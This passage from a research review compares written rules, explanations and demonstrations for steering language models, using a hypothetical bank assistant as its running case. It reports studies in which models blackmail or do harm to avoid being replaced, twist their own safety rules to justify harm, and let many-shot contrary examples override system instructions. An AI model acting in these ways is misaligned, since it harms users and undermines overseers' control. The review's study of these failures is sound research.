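|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% (never) | 70% (22) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% (16) | 67% (22) |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% (1) | 57% (43) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% (1) | 32% (6) |
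| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% (1) | 4% (1) |

This looks much like many-shot prompting. The instruction gives the model a starting preference, and the contrary examples gradually outweigh it. But models differ so much that the bank could not rely on a general number of examples, and it could not rely on asking the model either. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time.

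Variety in the replies seems to matter more than whether the model has to think about the question. In a follow-up, three models followed the instruction 43% of the time when they had to classify each question in one word, about as often as with a fixed phrase (39%). When they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random fact, the rate was 57% for one pair of topics and 69% for the other. One-word replies may be easier for induction heads to copy. However, Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse pattern, so the evidence that variety matters more comes from only two models.

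How often a model obeys can also depend heavily on what the instruction asks it to say. When the instruction asked for a fixed phrase, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 87% of the time if the phrase was true or fitted its trained values, such as "I love being helpful", and 6% of the time if the phrase was the opposite. The gap averaged only 12 percentage points across all 13 models, and when the instruction applied to full replies, some models had a large gap in the other direction.

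In small models, a trained habit can override an instruction even when no examples in the prompt contradict it. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong answer on a reading test. On questions the models could answer correctly, the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 4% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

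Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tried it on. With full replies, it raised the rate from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4. In one case, a request for Russian was followed by 43 French translations, and Hermes-4 inferred that the user must have wanted French. The inference has some basis, since a user who wanted Russian would probably have complained by then. In another case, Hermes-4 gave "USA" as the right answer in its reasoning but then answered "EU".

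If a model treats earlier replies as evidence of what the user wants, telling it where they came from should weaken their influence. The researchers tested this by telling six models that someone had written the replies in advance. Five then followed the instruction more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%. But Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, so the average gain was not significant, and each setting had only 15 trials.

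Other instructions about how to treat the examples can also change their effect. Afonin and Andriianov (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that telling a model to put safety first weakened the effect of harmful demonstrations on its answers to unrelated questions, while telling it to put the context first strengthened the effect.

A single sentence can sometimes undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as meaning another, using 870 pairs of words. In their example, if "letter" now means "mouse", the cat should chase a tiny gray "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59%. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse made "mouse" the preferred word again, although the same sentence had little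 effect without the instruction. The model may have just repeated a word it had recently read, and larger models might be better able to keep following the instruction.

### Does it matter who gives the instruction?

Companies usually put their rules in the system message, which is supposed to outrank what users write, but this protects the rules less than one might hope. *IHEval* (2025) found that models followed formatting rules slightly less well when the rules were in the system message instead of beside the user's question, and even less well when an earlier exchange came before the question. Together these changes lowered the score from 85.9 to 79.6, even though nothing in the conversation contradicted the system message. Performance fell further as more of the conversation contradicted it.

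Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the effect of the speaker's official role from that of the text's position. They tested 14 open models on conflicts between instructions, not conflicts between instructions and demonstrations. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later messages, every Qwen model followed the later messages most of the time, but OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy more often if the same text opened a user message, labeled as the operator's policy, than if it was in the system message.

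Order mattered too. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the assistant followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, but when they were in separate messages, it did so 23% to 63% of the time. Fewer than 3% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the assistant probably won't tell a bank that its instructions contradict each other.

Training can make models follow the ranking more closely. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 9,544 cases in which the system message and the user each asked for a different operation on the other's text. On tests unlike the training data, the models' resistance to conflicting lower-ranked instructions rose by 34 and 19 points. A model trained this way might also follow the bank's instructions over contrary examples, but the researchers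 did not test that.

### Evidence from training

The best evidence for the value of reasons comes from training, where examples and explanations change the model's weights. In the experiment from the first section, Kutasov and colleagues reduced a Claude model's misbehavior far more with demonstrations that included ethical reasoning than with ones that only showed good behavior. This shows what reasons add to demonstrations, but the experiment did not include a comparison with a written rule. The demonstrations with reasoning may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers produced them by adding instructions about values to the prompt and removed those instructions before training.

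They then tried conversations that looked much less like the test. The user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, whereas in the test the model itself had to decide what to do. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. But when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

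Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. They concluded that teaching principles and demonstrating good behavior together seemed to work best.

Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, reached a similar conclusion. They tested whether a model managing a company's email would do harm to avoid being replaced. The table shows how often it did.

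| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone did much worse than the combination. But as the number of demonstrations grew to 80,000, those with written reasoning eventually matched the combination on Qwen3-32B, with both close to zero. Documents may therefore be most valuable when good demonstrations are scarce.

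To find out what the documents should contain, the researchers wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third broke the rules down into detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehavior, so the benefit did not come only from giving reasons.

Explanations did help prevent one failure, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5 this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The bank could have the same trouble with "disclose commissions on mortgages", which an assistant might read as permission to hide every other commission.

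Other researchers have had less success with documents:

- Google DeepMind found that conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash on every alignment test, but documents only on most of them. Its early models could list the traits from the documents before they reliably showed them.
- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Documents about aligned AI gave much the same scores as documents about misaligned AI on realistic tests.
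- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of their documents was gone after 5,000 samples of unrelated training.

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the effect lasted through further training with rewards. Some of the disagreement could be because the OpenAI documents described how AI systems behave rather than explaining the reasons for a set of rules.

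### Would reasons work as well in a prompt?

There is some reason to expect explanations in a prompt to help. Demonstrations fit several rules, whether they are in a prompt or in training data, and in both cases an explanation can show which rule is meant. A model can also reread a sentence in its prompt as it writes each answer, so one sentence might have as much effect as many training documents. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding a description of the assistant to URIAL's examples made Llama 2 7B safer.

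On the other hand, Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents, while a prompt might have room for only a page. Text that comes after that page can also weaken its effect, as Camassa and Shiller's results show. Written instructions don't reliably beat examples in a prompt. PICACO's instructions beat examples for Confucian values on GPT-3.5 but not on Llama 3.1 8B.

Stating a rule may even make a model pay less attention to the demonstrations. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained a model to learn rules from example images. The model improved by about 12 points on both measures when the training prompts also stated the rule, compared with 17 and 22 points when the prompts left it out, and it relied less on the examples. This matters little if the stated rule is complete, but it could be a problem if the bank relies on its demonstrations to show the limits of "honest".

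The bank could test this on its own assistant with four prompts: one with the sentence about biased advice, one with the eight demonstrations, one with both, and one with neither. It would ask each version about the friend's advice to switch banks, then ask again after twenty exchanges in which the assistant had failed to disclose anything.
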